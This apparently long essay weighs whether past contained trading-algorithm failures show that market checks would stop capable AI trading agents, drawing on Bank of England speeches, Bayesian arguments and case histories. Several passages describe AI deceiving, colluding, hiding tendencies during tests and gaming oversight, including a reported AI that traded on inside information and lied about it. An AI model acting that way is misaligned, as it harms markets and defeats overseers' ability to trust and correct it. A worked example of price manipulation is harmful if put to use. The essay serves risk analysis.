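Regulators and exchanges have improved some of the checks within months. A simple breaker for single shares was running five weeks after the Flash Crash, and the more careful design replaced it later. In 2020 CME raised its overnight limit on share-index futures from 5% to 7% within seven months, to match the threshold for the first halt in share trading. It also began reopening those futures five minutes before shares after a halt, to give traders some idea of where prices stood. Permanent rules take much longer. The market-wide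 thresholds remained a trial until March 2022, when the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022) made them permanent, almost 12 years after the Flash Crash.

The table also slightly overstates the case that failures lead to reform. Regulation SCI covers exchanges and similar bodies, and does not impose its main duties on an ordinary broker such as Knight. The market access rule does apply to brokers, but it was already in force when Knight failed, and the SEC had proposed it in January 2010, before the Flash Crash, so it does not belong in the table as a response to either event. Some proposed reforms are never adopted. The CFTC proposed detailed rules for automated futures traders in 2015, withdrew them in 2020 and adopted broad principles for exchanges instead. In Europe, a law called MiFID II has required algorithmic traders since 2018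 to have effective systems and suitable risk controls. Min and Borch point out that it leaves firms to decide what counts as suitable, so a firm could comply without making markets much safer.

The figures in the last column are rough, but the doubling time behind them seems fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take over each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although the time horizons were less certain. An error of 10% would change the growth over a 25-month delay from 120 times to between about 75 and 200 times. That range is wide, but even its low end gives reason to doubt that rules will keep pace.

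But a longer time horizon on software tasks does not by itself show a greater ability to disrupt a market. Trading rewards judgment about other people, and METR's tests suggest that models' judgment is lagging. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor, quoted in the article, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

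Narayanan and Kapoor would also say that the comparison uses the wrong timescale. In their view, safety depends on when organisations put AI to work in consequential jobs, and that takes far longer than building a better model. Hospitals and courts still rely heavily on simple statistical tools because complicated ones are hard to test. They cite the Flash Crash as an example of regulators acting once a new area had become dangerous. But trading is an awkward example of slow adoption, because its firms compete on speed, keep their methods secret, and use models that can quickly pay for themselves. Tyler Capital handed its strategies over to machine learning more than a decade ago. Adoption was uneven, since most trading algorithms at the time of Min and Borch's research still followed rules written by people, but the firms that did adopt machine learning had not waited for new regulations.

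Delay in updating checks matters much more for some than for others. A margin requirement or a trading halt at a 7% fall needs no redesign when traders become more capable. Other checks depend on assumptions about what trouble will look like. The single-share breakers of 2010 were designed for a violent move within five minutes, after 9:45 a.m. Filters for erroneous orders are designed to catch orders that are unusually large, badly priced or duplicated. A capable agent could do damage with orders that are none of these, and regulators would then need to notice the new pattern, agree on a rule and wait for firms to install it. After the Flash Crash, regulators' staff needed nearly five months just to publish their findings.

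## The case that past algorithms were too simple to test the checks

Knight Capital's Power Peg and the program that sold futures in the Flash Crash had no information about trading halts, risk managers or regulators, and could not have used it if they had. People who doubt that the record is good evidence about AI consider this the most important fact about it, because it means the checks have a good history of stopping programs that did not react to being stopped.

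The doubters point to three abilities that past trading programs lacked. The first is strategic awareness, which means modelling other actors and the checks, and allowing for their reactions when choosing what to do. The second is planning, or working towards a result through many steps. The third is cross-institution action, in which one system, or many similar ones, affects several firms or markets at once. Many existing checks rest on assumptions that were fairly safe while trading programs could do none of this.

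Jonathan Hall has made the most detailed version of the argument. He is a former trader and an outside member of the Financial Policy Committee (FPC), the Bank of England body that watches for threats to the UK financial system. In *Monsters in the deep?*, a May 2024 speech, Hall (2024) described "deep trading agents", neural networks that would choose and carry out trading strategies. A neural network learns its behaviour from data, so nobody writes its rules and even its makers find it hard to predict. Hall called the speech a thought experiment about future systems and said he saw nothing of the kind in the market at the time.

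He imagined two such agents. "Val" estimates an asset's fair value, buys when the price is below it and sells when the price is above it. "Flo" studies the other traders, works out who will have to buy or sell, and trades before they do, even if this pushes the price further from fair value.

### Traders that know about the checks

A kill switch or a trading halt works most simply when the failing system does not react to it. Flo would react, because its whole method is reacting to others. Hall pointed out that traders act under constraints, such as risk limits, stop-loss limits and regulators' rules, as well as on information. A trader like Flo could use other firms' checks to predict what those firms will soon be forced to do.

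Suppose a fund must sell a million shares if their price falls from $100 to $95. A trader who works this out could borrow 200,000 shares, sell them at an average of $97 and push the price down to $95. The fund's forced sale then takes the price to $90, and the trader buys the shares back at an average of $92, for a profit of $1 million. Each of the trader's orders could pass the usual limits on size, price and credit, and the forced sale, which was meant as a safeguard, would cause much of the damage.

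People can do this too, and Hall acknowledged that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) polices it through its market abuse rules. He worried more about what Flo might learn from experience. Val loses money when supply and demand shift suddenly, but Flo can profit from the shift, so it might learn that it makes the most money in unstable markets and start to amplify shocks. Hall noted that this tendency could stay hidden on normal days, in which case a firm that tested Flo in a calm market would not detect it.

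Testing and certification are also checks, and they rely on a system behaving the same way in the test as in the market. Hall wanted firms to establish whether an agent values complying with the rules or only values not getting caught. Either kind of agent would behave the same way while it expected to be watched. *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (2026), an article in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞, reports that Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, has compared AI models to teenagers, who lie about what they have done and behave differently when nobody is looking.

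The economist Jon Danielsson reaches a similar conclusion from economic theory. *AI and financial stability* (Danielsson, 2025) treats AI as a rational agent that maximises something, partly because economists already think in those terms. It cites an experiment in which researchers told an AI to obey securities law and maximise profits, and the AI traded on inside information and lied about it. A rule constrains a pure maximiser only to the extent that breaking it reduces whatever the system is maximising. Power Peg wasn't maximising anything, so its history isn't evidence of how well the checks would work against a system that is.

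### Harm in small steps

The checks on prices detect sudden moves, within five minutes, an hour or a single day. This is sensible for malfunctions, since a program stuck in a loop is unlikely to spread its orders out over time.

A system that plans might have a reason to push a share's price down slowly enough to avoid a trading pause. A 5% price band limits the speed of a fall but not its total size, because the band follows the share's recent average price down. A share whose price falls by 1% every five minutes would stay well inside the band, losing 11% in an hour and 54% over a full trading day without triggering a pause. Few traders could push a large company's shares that far, and a slow fall gives other people time to notice a bargain or ask questions.

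Planning also makes it harder to identify which order was harmful. An agent might build up a position over several weeks, buy options that pay out if prices swing, and then, on an afternoon when few others are buying, withdraw its offers to trade. Pre-trade controls would check each order as it arrived and flag none of them. Investigators could piece the sequence together only after the trades were done, as they did with the deceptive orders before the Flash Crash.

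Older algorithms could spread a sale over hours, but only on a schedule that people had written. Machine learning in trading was also mostly basic when Hall spoke. He cited a survey by the Dutch markets regulator of firms that trade with their own money. The firms used machine learning widely, but mainly simple statistical methods that predicted short-term price moves from recent prices and the orders waiting to trade. Most saw promise in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Reinforcement learning is the most likely route to something like Flo.

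### Failures that belong to no single firm

Knight's staff could stop the router because it belonged to their firm. The market access rule, capital requirements and kill switches also rely on the problem being inside one institution, where someone can stop it.

Val shows how that could stop being true without anyone making a mistake. In a long calm period it outperforms human traders, so investors move their money to it and the humans leave. Hall saw this happen on a small scale. Early in his career, traders raced to respond to the monthly US jobs figures, and he thinks no sensible person would now expect to make money that way. Once firms agree on the best kind of model, they have little reason to pay for a different one. Hall said his intuition was that new models might make the market more diverse at first and more uniform later.

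Crowding also encourages funds to borrow. Ignoring interest, a strategy that earns 2% on its assets returns 10% to investors if the fund holds five dollars of assets for each dollar of their money. If competition cuts the 2% to 1%, the fund needs ten dollars of assets per investor dollar to return the same 10%. A 10% fall in the assets would then wipe out the investors' money, compared with a 20% fall before. Hall compared this to Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998 before the Federal Reserve coordinated a rescue. LTCM was run by people, so the mechanism doesn't depend on AI, but Hall expects AI to push more of the market into the same position.

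Systems like Flo and its "cousins" that trade against each other for long enough can learn to compete less, which earns them all more, without anyone telling them to collude. They can also influence how the others learn, which researchers call opponent shaping. A system could therefore behave differently in autumn than it did when its owner tested it in spring, even if nobody has changed the code.

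Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC from 2021 to 2025, worried more about suppliers. He warned that many firms might come to rely on the same few underlying AI models or data sources, and so receive the same signal at the same time. Each firm could meet every rule that applied to it, and its regulator would see only a small part of the problem. He and Lily Bailey had made a similar argument about deep learning in a 2020 paper.

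Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann have applied this to financial crises. When a shock arrives, each bank has to decide whether to keep lending and trading or pull its money out before the others do. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that AI could decide so quickly that a crisis that once took days or weeks would take minutes or hours. This matters for checks that depend on people meeting and agreeing, as Knight's rescuers did over a weekend. Danielsson and Uthemann accept that AI could also calm a crisis if it judged the shock minor and kept lending and trading. The danger is that, in either case, it would decide before officials could influence it.

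In November 2026 the FPC raised a version of this concern, warning that AI agents could move deposits and investments faster and leave firms and regulators less time to respond (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). It added that this could happen even if every system did what its owner intended. Checks would then have no malfunction to detect.

### How the Bank of England's view moved

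Hall gave evidence to the House of Commons Treasury Committee on 15 October 2025. *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*, by the journalist Les Commons, reported him as saying that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, but would keep watching for herding and for closer links between important markets. If the Bank became concerned, he said, it would normally speak first to the firms involved and then to other regulators.

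The committee later accused the Bank of taking a "wait and see" approach. Breeden (2026) rejected this in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter dated 1 April. She wrote that the evidence suggested firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would create systemic risk, but she expected the risks to grow, "potentially rapidly", because more firms intended to use it. She described existing regulation as flexible and effective, and said the Bank was continuing to review whether it needed further guardrails. The Bank was also working with foreign counterparts on simulations of when AI agents might herd.

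By the summer, Breeden was less comfortable with the rules themselves. In *Agents of change*, a speech to a European Central Bank conference on 30 June, Breeden (2026) told central bankers that their frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". She thought it unrealistic to rely on a person to approve everything an agent does. She also said that regulators, who had been asking whether firms can use models well, should now also ask whether the financial system can observe and contain what the models do.

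Breeden's account of current trading had hardly changed. Firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research. What had surprised the Bank that spring was a jump in the ability of AI models to find weaknesses in software, and Breeden called cyber risk her most immediate concern. So the Bank became more worried because of what AI could do outside markets, not because of a market failure. That is reasonable if the abilities carry over from hacking to trading, since finding a gap in trading rules, like finding one in software, takes patience and a model of how the defender will respond. But the Bank inferred that they would carry over and had not observed it.

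Hall returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in *Principals and Agents*, a speech to a workshop on quantitative finance, according to the Bank of England's *Speeches* list. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reported that Hall warned of agents colluding, amplifying volatility and threatening the supply of liquidity. Hall had already raised the first two dangers in his 2024 speech, but there he mentioned lower liquidity mainly as something one study found when simulated traders learned to collude.

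Two weeks later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) stated that recent incidents had further illustrated how hard it is to align and control individual agents and groups of interacting agents. The FPC still considered the use of agents in systemically important financial functions limited. Over 13 months, the Bank had become noticeably less confident that existing rules would cope with the near future, although its description of the present had changed very little.

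### A kill switch for the whole market

In her June speech, Breeden also raised the idea of guardrails that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She compared them to circuit breakers and kill switches. She raised this as a question for the Bank to explore in its simulations and did not propose a rule.

The idea could mean at least two things. One is a halt for everybody, like the existing market-wide halts in the United States. It would add something only if it responded to a sign of trouble other than a falling index, such as a surge of near-identical orders from many firms. The other is a switch that cuts off only AI agents, which would require the authorities to know which orders came from agents. The FPC's November work suggests that this is not straightforward. Business Quarter reported that institutions will need to establish which system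 started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had.

A selective switch could also do harm. If agents supplied much of the market's liquidity, removing them all at once would recreate the worst part of the Flash Crash, when many automated firms left a falling market together. The switch would also leave the agents' existing positions in place. Knight still had to find a buyer for its positions after disconnecting Power Peg, and hundreds of firms might have to find buyers at the same time.

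Someone also has to decide when to use the switch. Hall described an experiment in which researchers altered a picture of a panda in a way people could not see, and a neural network became extremely confident that it showed a gibbon. A tiny change in market prices might likewise flip a trading model from "buy" to "strong sell". Hall thought a person would find it extremely difficult to tell whether the model had made an error or had noticed something important. Knight's managers at least knew that they had not meant to buy all those shares. Officials watching a thousand agents sell may not know whether they are seeing a fault or a correct response to bad news. If the response is correct, using the switch would trap investors who had good reason to sell.

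### Bankruptcy, prosecution and hard limits

According to this argument, nobody has tried the checks against capable agents, so even a long list of contained failures is little evidence either way about whether the checks would work against them. Someone who already thought that trading halts would handle a strategic AI system can still think so, but needs reasons other than these past failures.

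One such reason is that the agents have owners. Courts can't bankrupt or imprison a program, but they can do both to the people who run it, who will therefore want limits on anything that might ruin them. Hall accepts much of this. He thinks a manager who chooses a complicated model over a simple one is responsible for whatever goes wrong because of the difference, and that this responsibility has made trading firms cautious. The caution seems to have lasted. In November, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reported that traders expected to keep their jobs for a while, partly because of the risk of rogue agents.

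But fear of ruin only prevents harm that the owner can foresee. LTCM's partners had their own fortunes in the fund and borrowed heavily anyway, because they did not believe they were taking a ruinous risk. A manager whose copy of Flo has behaved perfectly for two years is in a similar position. An owner's losses also normally stop when the firm's capital runs out, and lenders and trading partners bear the rest. If a thousand firms each act sensibly but together cause damage, a prosecutor may find nobody to charge. The FPC has listed accountability, liability and compensation as unresolved when automated transactions turn out badly.

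The argument that hard limits hold whatever the trader intends is harder to answer. Hall wants every deep trading algorithm to have tightly monitored risk and stop-loss limits, as well as human oversight and a kill switch. The usual reply is that firms set these limits, and firms give more money to traders who do well. Hall's account of Val depends on their doing the same for successful AI. An agent that starts with $10 million may have $1 billion after three good years, though the firm may have learned little in that time about how it behaves in a crisis. Limits at separate firms also don't cap the total a model controls across the market. If 200 firms each allow the same model $50 million, it controls $10 billion without any firm breaking a rule.

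That reply shows a weakness in limits that other rules could address. A regulator could cap the total that any one model manages, or require more capital from firms whose systems trade alike. Neither rule would require anyone to understand what the systems were planning. The case that past algorithms were too simple is most convincing for checks that depend on spotting something odd, and much less convincing for margin and other checks that make a large position expensive to hold.

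Strategic awareness might even help. Hall was cautiously optimistic about a training method that Anthropic, an AI company, published in 2022. The method teaches a model to judge its own output against a written "constitution". He suggested that regulators or exchanges could require a trading agent's constitution to include their rule book. An agent trained this way might recognise the purpose of a halt and stop selling before anyone forced it to, which no older algorithm could do. Its owner would still have to find out whether it had absorbed the rules or had learned when to appear to follow them. Hall thought firms would need to keep testing for this and reinforcing the rules, because a model that continues to learn can forget what it learned earlier.

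## What a record of contained failures can and cannot show

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that trading algorithms have malfunctioned 20 times and every failure stayed contained. Bayes' rule shows how far this record should move someone who is unsure between two explanations. It multiplies their initial odds of the first explanation against the second by the probability of the record under the first, divided by its probability under the second.

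Suppose that, on the robust-checks reading, the checks contain 99% of simple algorithms' failures. Suppose the figure is the same on the simple-algorithms reading, since simple algorithms are easy to contain. The probability that all 20 failures in the record would be contained is then 0.99^20, or about 0.82, on either reading. Because the probabilities are equal, someone who began by thinking the robust-checks reading twice as likely as its rival should still think so, even after another hundred contained failures.

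The record is strong evidence against a third hypothesis, that the checks barely work and contain only 80% of failures. If that were true, the probability of containing all 20 of 20 failures would be only 0.012. The record is about 71 times as probable under either of the other two readings.

This may be why both sides feel that history supports them. Someone who starts by giving each of the three hypotheses a one-third chance ends up with under 1% on "the checks barely work" and nearly 50% on each of the other two. Their confidence has risen by about half both that the checks are robust and that the algorithms were simple.

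Failures by capable agents would be much more informative. Suppose 99% of these would stay contained under the robust-checks reading, but only 70% under the simple-algorithms reading. One contained failure would then favour the robust-checks reading by only 1.4 to 1, but nine in a row would favour it by about 23 to 1. One uncontained failure would favour the simple-algorithms reading by 30 to 1.

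The figure of 71 to 1 depends on the choice of 80% as the rival. If the rival is instead that the checks contain 95% of failures, the same record gives odds of only 2.3 to 1. The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo warns about this kind of comparison in *Severe Testing* (2025), using the example of a single white swan. Seeing one overwhelmingly favors the hypothesis that 90% of swans are white over the hypothesis that all are black, because it rules the latter out, but it does almost nothing to show that the figure is 90% and not 30%.

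### How high the failure rate could still be

Surgeons face the same problem when an operation has gone well every time. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) explains how to find the highest risk still compatible with a clean record. If the risk is *p* each time, the chance of *n* independent operations without an accident is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound. For 20 operations, the bound is about 14%, and the approximation 3/*n* gives 15%.

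So 20 contained failures are compatible with checks that fail one time in seven. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 299 contained failures and no uncontained ones. The 95% means that if the true rate were above 14%, a run of 20 contained failures would occur less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 14%, because that probability depends on what one believed beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that even starting assumptions designed to be neutral can give conflicting results. After 20 contained failures and no uncontained ones, two common assumptions give a 4.5% and a 2.4% chance that the next failure is uncontained.

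The bound applies only if the failures are independent, of the same kind, and equally likely to escape containment. Trading failures don't fit these conditions well. US regulators changed the checks several times after 2010. The failures also may not be independent, because a faulty program is probably easier to contain in a year when banks are healthy and buyers are plentiful, so good and bad outcomes may both come in long runs.

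Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show how much dependence between outcomes can matter. Their model adds one number, the probability that one failure follows another. Suppose here that an uncontained failure has a 90% chance of being followed by another. If the checks contain only 80% of failures in the long run, the chance of 20 contained failures in a row then rises from 1.2% to 49%. If the same clustering applies to the 99% hypothesis, the odds favoring 99% over 80% fall from 71 to 1 to about 2 to 1. In the extreme case where every outcome repeats the previous one, 20 contained failures provide no more evidence than one.

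Clustering of this sort is plausible because financial crises are rare. A typical rich country has a crisis in about one year out of 43, according to figures cited by Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*. If twenty algorithm failures were scattered at random over the years, an average of about 0.5 would fall in a crisis year. The record therefore gives very little evidence about malfunctions that occur when the rest of the system is already weak.

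With AI agents, it would be even harder to assume that failures are independent. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve researchers (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), argues that financial stability depends on most problems staying within one institution, so that the others can absorb them. A fault in a system that many institutions share would hit them all at the same time.

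### Severe tests

Mayo asks how hard a test a claim has passed. Her severity requirement is that the evidence must agree with the claim and that the claim would very probably have done worse on the test if it were false. Severity measures how thoroughly someone has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is.

On the illustrative numbers, the claim that the checks contain at least 80% of simple algorithms' failures passes a severe test, because if it were false, the probability of containing all 20 failures would have been at most about 1%. The claim that the checks would contain capable agents does not pass a severe test, because if it were false and the simple-algorithms reading were correct, the probability of a perfect record would still have been 82%.

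The requirement is most useful for narrow claims. A broker can send thousands of oversized test orders at its own order limit and see whether any get through. This is a severe test of whether the limit rejects oversized orders, and it needs no AI, but it doesn't test whether an agent could persuade an employee to raise the limit. Testing that would mean letting an agent try, in a simulation or under close supervision, and the agent would have to be good enough to find a weakness if there was one. Mayo notes that a sincere attempt to find flaws is not sufficient, so a weak agent's failure would prove little.

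A claim that has not passed a severe test may still be true. The argument that a position limit works regardless of the trader's motives doesn't rest on the historical record, so the record's weakness doesn't count against it. Many Bayesians reject severity because they think that once the data are in, only the probabilities of those data under each hypothesis matter. But the record cannot separate the two readings by their method either.

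### When traders adapt to the rules

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas gave a different reason to distrust past regularities. He criticised the use of statistical models of the economy to predict the effects of new policies. The models summarised how people had behaved under the old policies. But people base their decisions partly on the policies they expect, so a new policy changes the behaviour that the models took as fixed.

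One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for companies that invest in equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated its effect assuming that companies would regard it as permanent. But governments often use such credits to fight recessions and then withdraw them. A company that expects a credit to disappear has a strong reason to invest while it lasts. Lucas calculated that if the credit was typically off for five years and on for one, switching it on would have about 4.5 times the estimated effect. He thought a more realistic treatment of delays would reduce that somewhat.

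"Under these trading halts, nearly all failures stay contained" is a similar regularity. It depends on both the halts and how the failing programs behaved. Power Peg would have sent the same orders whatever the halts were, so its behaviour is a good guide to how a similar program would act under different halts. An agent that knows about the halts might choose different orders because of them.

Lucas's critique has limits, some of which he stated himself. He thought it mattered only occasionally for short-term forecasting, and by the same reasoning it is reasonable to expect the next coding error in an ordinary order router to stay contained. His argument is also about how the same people respond to new rules, whereas here the rules might stay the same while new kinds of trader arrive. In a footnote he treated technological change as a separate reason for economic relationships to drift,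 and the arrival of AI agents looks more like that, at least until they begin to learn the rules. The critique also does not predict that adaptation will be harmful, and the traders who held back just before halts, for example, were adapting too.

Danielsson and Uthemann apply Lucas's argument to financial regulation. They think it poses a serious problem for rules meant to protect the whole system, but generally not for day-to-day supervision, where data are plentiful, the rules mostly stay fixed and mistakes do little damage.

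Lucas's argument applies to only part of margin. The requirement to post cash is safe from it, because a trader cannot escape the requirement by changing how it trades. But clearing houses normally set the amount using past price movements, which past traders produced. Danielsson and Uthemann distinguish risk measured this way from the risk that traders create by reacting to one another, which often shows up only in a crisis. If agents made large price moves more common, a deposit meant to cover 99 losses out of 100 would cover fewer, even if every trader had paid in full.

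### Which events get counted

All these calculations assume a fair list of failures, which is hard to compile. If a pre-trade control blocks a disastrous order, there may be nothing for a regulator to investigate, so the list leaves out some of the checks' best successes. Failures that spread widely may be left out too, because they acquire many other causes and people are more likely to remember them as financial crises than as algorithms' mistakes. The first omission makes the checks look worse and the second makes them look better, and it isn't clear which effect is larger. Counting only brief glitches as "algorithmic failures" would also make such failures appear contained, simply because of the definition.

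The crash of October 1987 shows how much can depend on one decision. Many large investors were using portfolio insurance, a strategy meant to limit losses by selling shares or futures as prices fell. Carlson (2006), in *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, explains that computer models worked out how much to hold in shares at each price level. The insurers ran the models periodically and traded in batches. The official inquiry, by the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), blamed "mechanical, price-insensitive selling" for making an initial decline much worse. On 19 October three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares, and three insurers sold futures equivalent to another $2.8 billion.

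American selling programs can hardly have caused all the market falls around the world in October 1987, though the American crash sounds a lot like an algorithmic failure and the programs may have made it faster. Roll (1988), in *The International Crash of October 1987*, found that 19 of 23 national markets fell by more than 20% that month. The American fall was the fifth smallest in local currency, and several Asian markets had started to drop sharply first. This is the best evidence against the theory that portfolio insurance and computerised trading fed on each other, which *Stock Market Crashes* (1993) called perhaps the most widely held view of the crash. The task force also found that some aggressive investors sold because they expected the insurers to sell, so people who planned ahead were part of the mechanism too.

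It is also debatable whether the 1987 crash was contained. No clearing house or major investment bank defaulted, and the US economy kept growing, but the crash endangered many firms and needed so much help from the Federal Reserve that it is hard to call contained. Nygaard (2020), in *The Federal Reserve's Response to the 1987 Market Crash (U.S. Historical)*, describes how the Federal Reserve promised to supply liquidity and pressed large banks to keep lending. It also let the bank holding company Continental Illinois exceed a legal cap on lending to its subsidiary First Options, which cleared options trades in Chicago. One official said at the time that the options exchange would otherwise have shut down. Robert Kirby, a member of the task force, told the Los Angeles Times that he had not realised "we were teetering on the brink" (*Brady Panel Stint an Eye-Opener for Kirby*).

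Adding 1987 to the illustrative record as one uncontained failure raises the upper bound on the rate at which containment fails from 14% to 21%. It also cuts the odds in favour of 99% containment over 80% from 71:1 to about 3.5:1. The odds between the two main readings don't change, because portfolio insurance followed simple rules, and under both readings such a failure has a 1% chance of spreading.

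There is a good argument for leaving out the 1987 crash, because market-wide halts were introduced only after it, so it did not test today's checks. The same argument applies to contained failures from that period. Where the right classification remains uncertain, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) offers a cautious method from another field, which is to repeat the calculation for each classification the evidence allows and keep the least reassuring answer. Here that answer would be 21%.

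### Cases that could separate the readings

Cases where the two readings predict different outcomes would be more useful than a longer list of similar failures, which would not help much. Finding such cases means varying the checks and the actors separately.

| | Simple actors | Strategic actors |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong checks** | Both readings: failures usually stay contained | Robust-checks reading: failures usually stay contained. Simple-algorithms reading: failures often spread |
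| **Weak checks** | Robust-checks reading: failures often spread. Simple-algorithms reading: failures usually stay contained anyway | Both readings: failures often spread |

Most of the familiar record involves simple programs in markets with fairly strong checks, where both explanations predict contained failures. Their predictions differ for simple programs facing weak checks, for which there are real cases, and for strategic actors facing strong checks. Capable AI agents have hardly any trading record, so for now the evidence on strategic actors must come mostly from people.

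Sorting real events into the table takes judgment. Knight's outer checks were much stronger than its inner ones, and a market can have excellent margin rules but poor defences against slow manipulation. An observer also needs to rate the checks by the rules in force before the failure. If the observer calls checks strong because a failure stayed contained, the top row will confirm the robust-checks reading whatever happens.

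Both readings could also be right about the past. Perhaps containment required both good checks and simple programs, and failures would have spread if either had been missing. In that case, simple programs would do serious damage in markets with weak checks, as the robust-checks reading predicts, and strategic actors would often get past strong checks, as the simple-algorithms reading predicts. The checks would have helped contain past failures, but relying on them for capable agents would still be a mistake.

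## Markets where the checks were missing, weak or harmful

If simple trading programs did lasting damage in markets with poor checks, that would suggest that robust checks contained the failures elsewhere, while limited damage would suggest that the failures were contained because the algorithms were simple. No market has removed every check at once, but several have lacked important checks or had checks that backfired.

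### Sterling falls 9% in 38 seconds

Currency markets have no general rule for halting trading. In 2016, two of the main platforms for spot trading, the exchange of currencies at current prices, had some pre-trade controls but no circuit breakers. Market makers had no formal duty to keep offering prices. Just after midnight in London on 7 October, the pound fell almost 9% against the dollar in 38 seconds. *The sterling ‘flash event’ of 7 October 2016* (Bank for International Settlements, 2017), a report by a group of central banks, reconstructs the fall from trading records.

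Few people trade sterling at that hour. In the first eight seconds the pound fell from $1.2600 to $1.2494, with £252 million changing hands on one large platform, mostly in sales by traders in a hurry. The market absorbed these sales well, but the lower price then began to trigger more selling. Some came from stop-loss orders, and more came from dealers in currency options, which are contracts whose value depends on the exchange rate. Dealers protect themselves by trading the currency itself, and that night they had to sell more pounds as the pound fell. Some of them automate this hedging, and the programs may not account for how many buyers are available.

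The BIS estimated that hedging and clients' orders could have required up to £3.5 billion of sales as the pound fell. Only a little over £2 billion traded on the two most important venues in the ten minutes around the fall. By 00:07:34 several platforms had run out of orders to buy pounds, and the price fell from $1.20 at that point to $1.1491 in a trade seven seconds later.

The pound was back above $1.20 within about 20 seconds, and by 00:20 it had settled 2.2% below its starting price. Other markets hardly reacted, no systemically important institution lost a serious amount, and no authority stepped in. The need for automatic selling levelled off at about the prices where the pound hit bottom, so the market may have steadied partly because that selling had finished.

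One venue did have halts, and they may have done harm. CME paused its sterling futures for ten seconds at 00:07:15, and 14 seconds after that pause began, the futures reached their lowest permitted price. Many automated market makers use the futures price to set their own prices and to hedge, so the halts made it harder for them to trade in the spot market. The BIS thought this may have deepened the fall, although it could not separate the first pause's effect from that of the plunge just before it. Market makers also had their own automatic cut-offs. Those that stopped stayed out for two to 30 minutes, and many needed a manager's approval to return. Many institutions said they were content to have stayed out, even though buying at the bottom would have been very profitable.

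This case and the disturbance in US government bonds on 15 October 2014 both support the view that the algorithms were simple, on the question of whether a market needs a general halt to recover. In the 2014 disturbance, the yield on ten-year bonds swung through a range of 0.37 percentage points and finished the day close to where it started. No trading halt interrupted the related futures, though liquidity took about a week to return to normal.

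The sterling market had no general halt in October 2016, but it did have other checks, including firms' own risk limits. Some firms had improved theirs after January 2015, when Switzerland's central bank stopped holding the franc down against the euro and the franc rose by about 41% in 20 minutes. News caused that move, so it was not a malfunction. Automated market makers withdrew, as some did from sterling the following year, and the central bank had to steady the market by trading within a range of prices. Several firms told the BIS that the experience had led them to set their risk limits and trading methods more carefully, and that this helped them in October 2016.

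### Forced selling in crypto

The crypto crash of 10 and 11 October 2025 hit a market with far more borrowing. It began after President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on Chinese imports. Bitcoin fell by more than 14%, from $122,574 to $104,783, according to CoinShares' *Billions in liquidations*. On the exchange Binance, a smaller token, ATOM, briefly dropped from $4 to a tenth of a cent. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025) notes that crypto trades around the clock without automatic trading halts.

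Much of the trading is in perpetual futures, contracts that follow a token's price and never expire. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) reports that some exchanges let traders hold positions worth up to 125 times their deposit, compared with about 10 to 15 times for share-index futures at CME. The exchange relies on software to close losing positions before the deposit runs out.

Suppose a trader deposits $1,000 and buys $10,000 of exposure to bitcoin. A 10% fall would use up the whole deposit, so the software sells the position after a 9% fall, when $100 is left. This sale is called a forced liquidation. But if the price falls 12% at once, the position loses $1,200 and the trader's account is $200 short. The exchange normally covers such shortfalls from an insurance fund.

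When many accounts can't cover their losses at once and the fund can't make up the shortfall, the exchange turns to automatic deleveraging. Its software closes some profitable positions on the other side of the market and uses part of the winners' profits to fill the gap. Most exchanges rank the winners by profit multiplied by leverage (the size of a trader's position relative to their deposit) and start with the highest. This works even when nobody wants to buy, because the exchange cancels winning positions against losing ones. But it is unfair to traders who judged the market correctly, and it can close a position that someone was using to protect other holdings.

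*Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) records that several major exchanges used automatic deleveraging during the crash. Hyperliquid, an exchange whose trades are public, closed $2.1 billion of positions this way in 12 minutes. Chitra calculates that Hyperliquid took $45 million to $51.7 million more from winning traders than it needed to, and that Binance overused the method by far more. By the end of November, the value of open positions on Hyperliquid had fallen by nearly half, while Binance's had recovered. Some traders blamed the fall on Hyperliquid's aggressive use of deleveraging, so a check that keeps an exchange solvent during a crash may drive customers away afterwards.

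Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, used Hyperliquid's records to find out whether the forced sales fed on each other. The study measures a branching ratio, λ, which is the number of dollars of further forced selling that each dollar of forced selling causes:

λ = *k* × *ρ*

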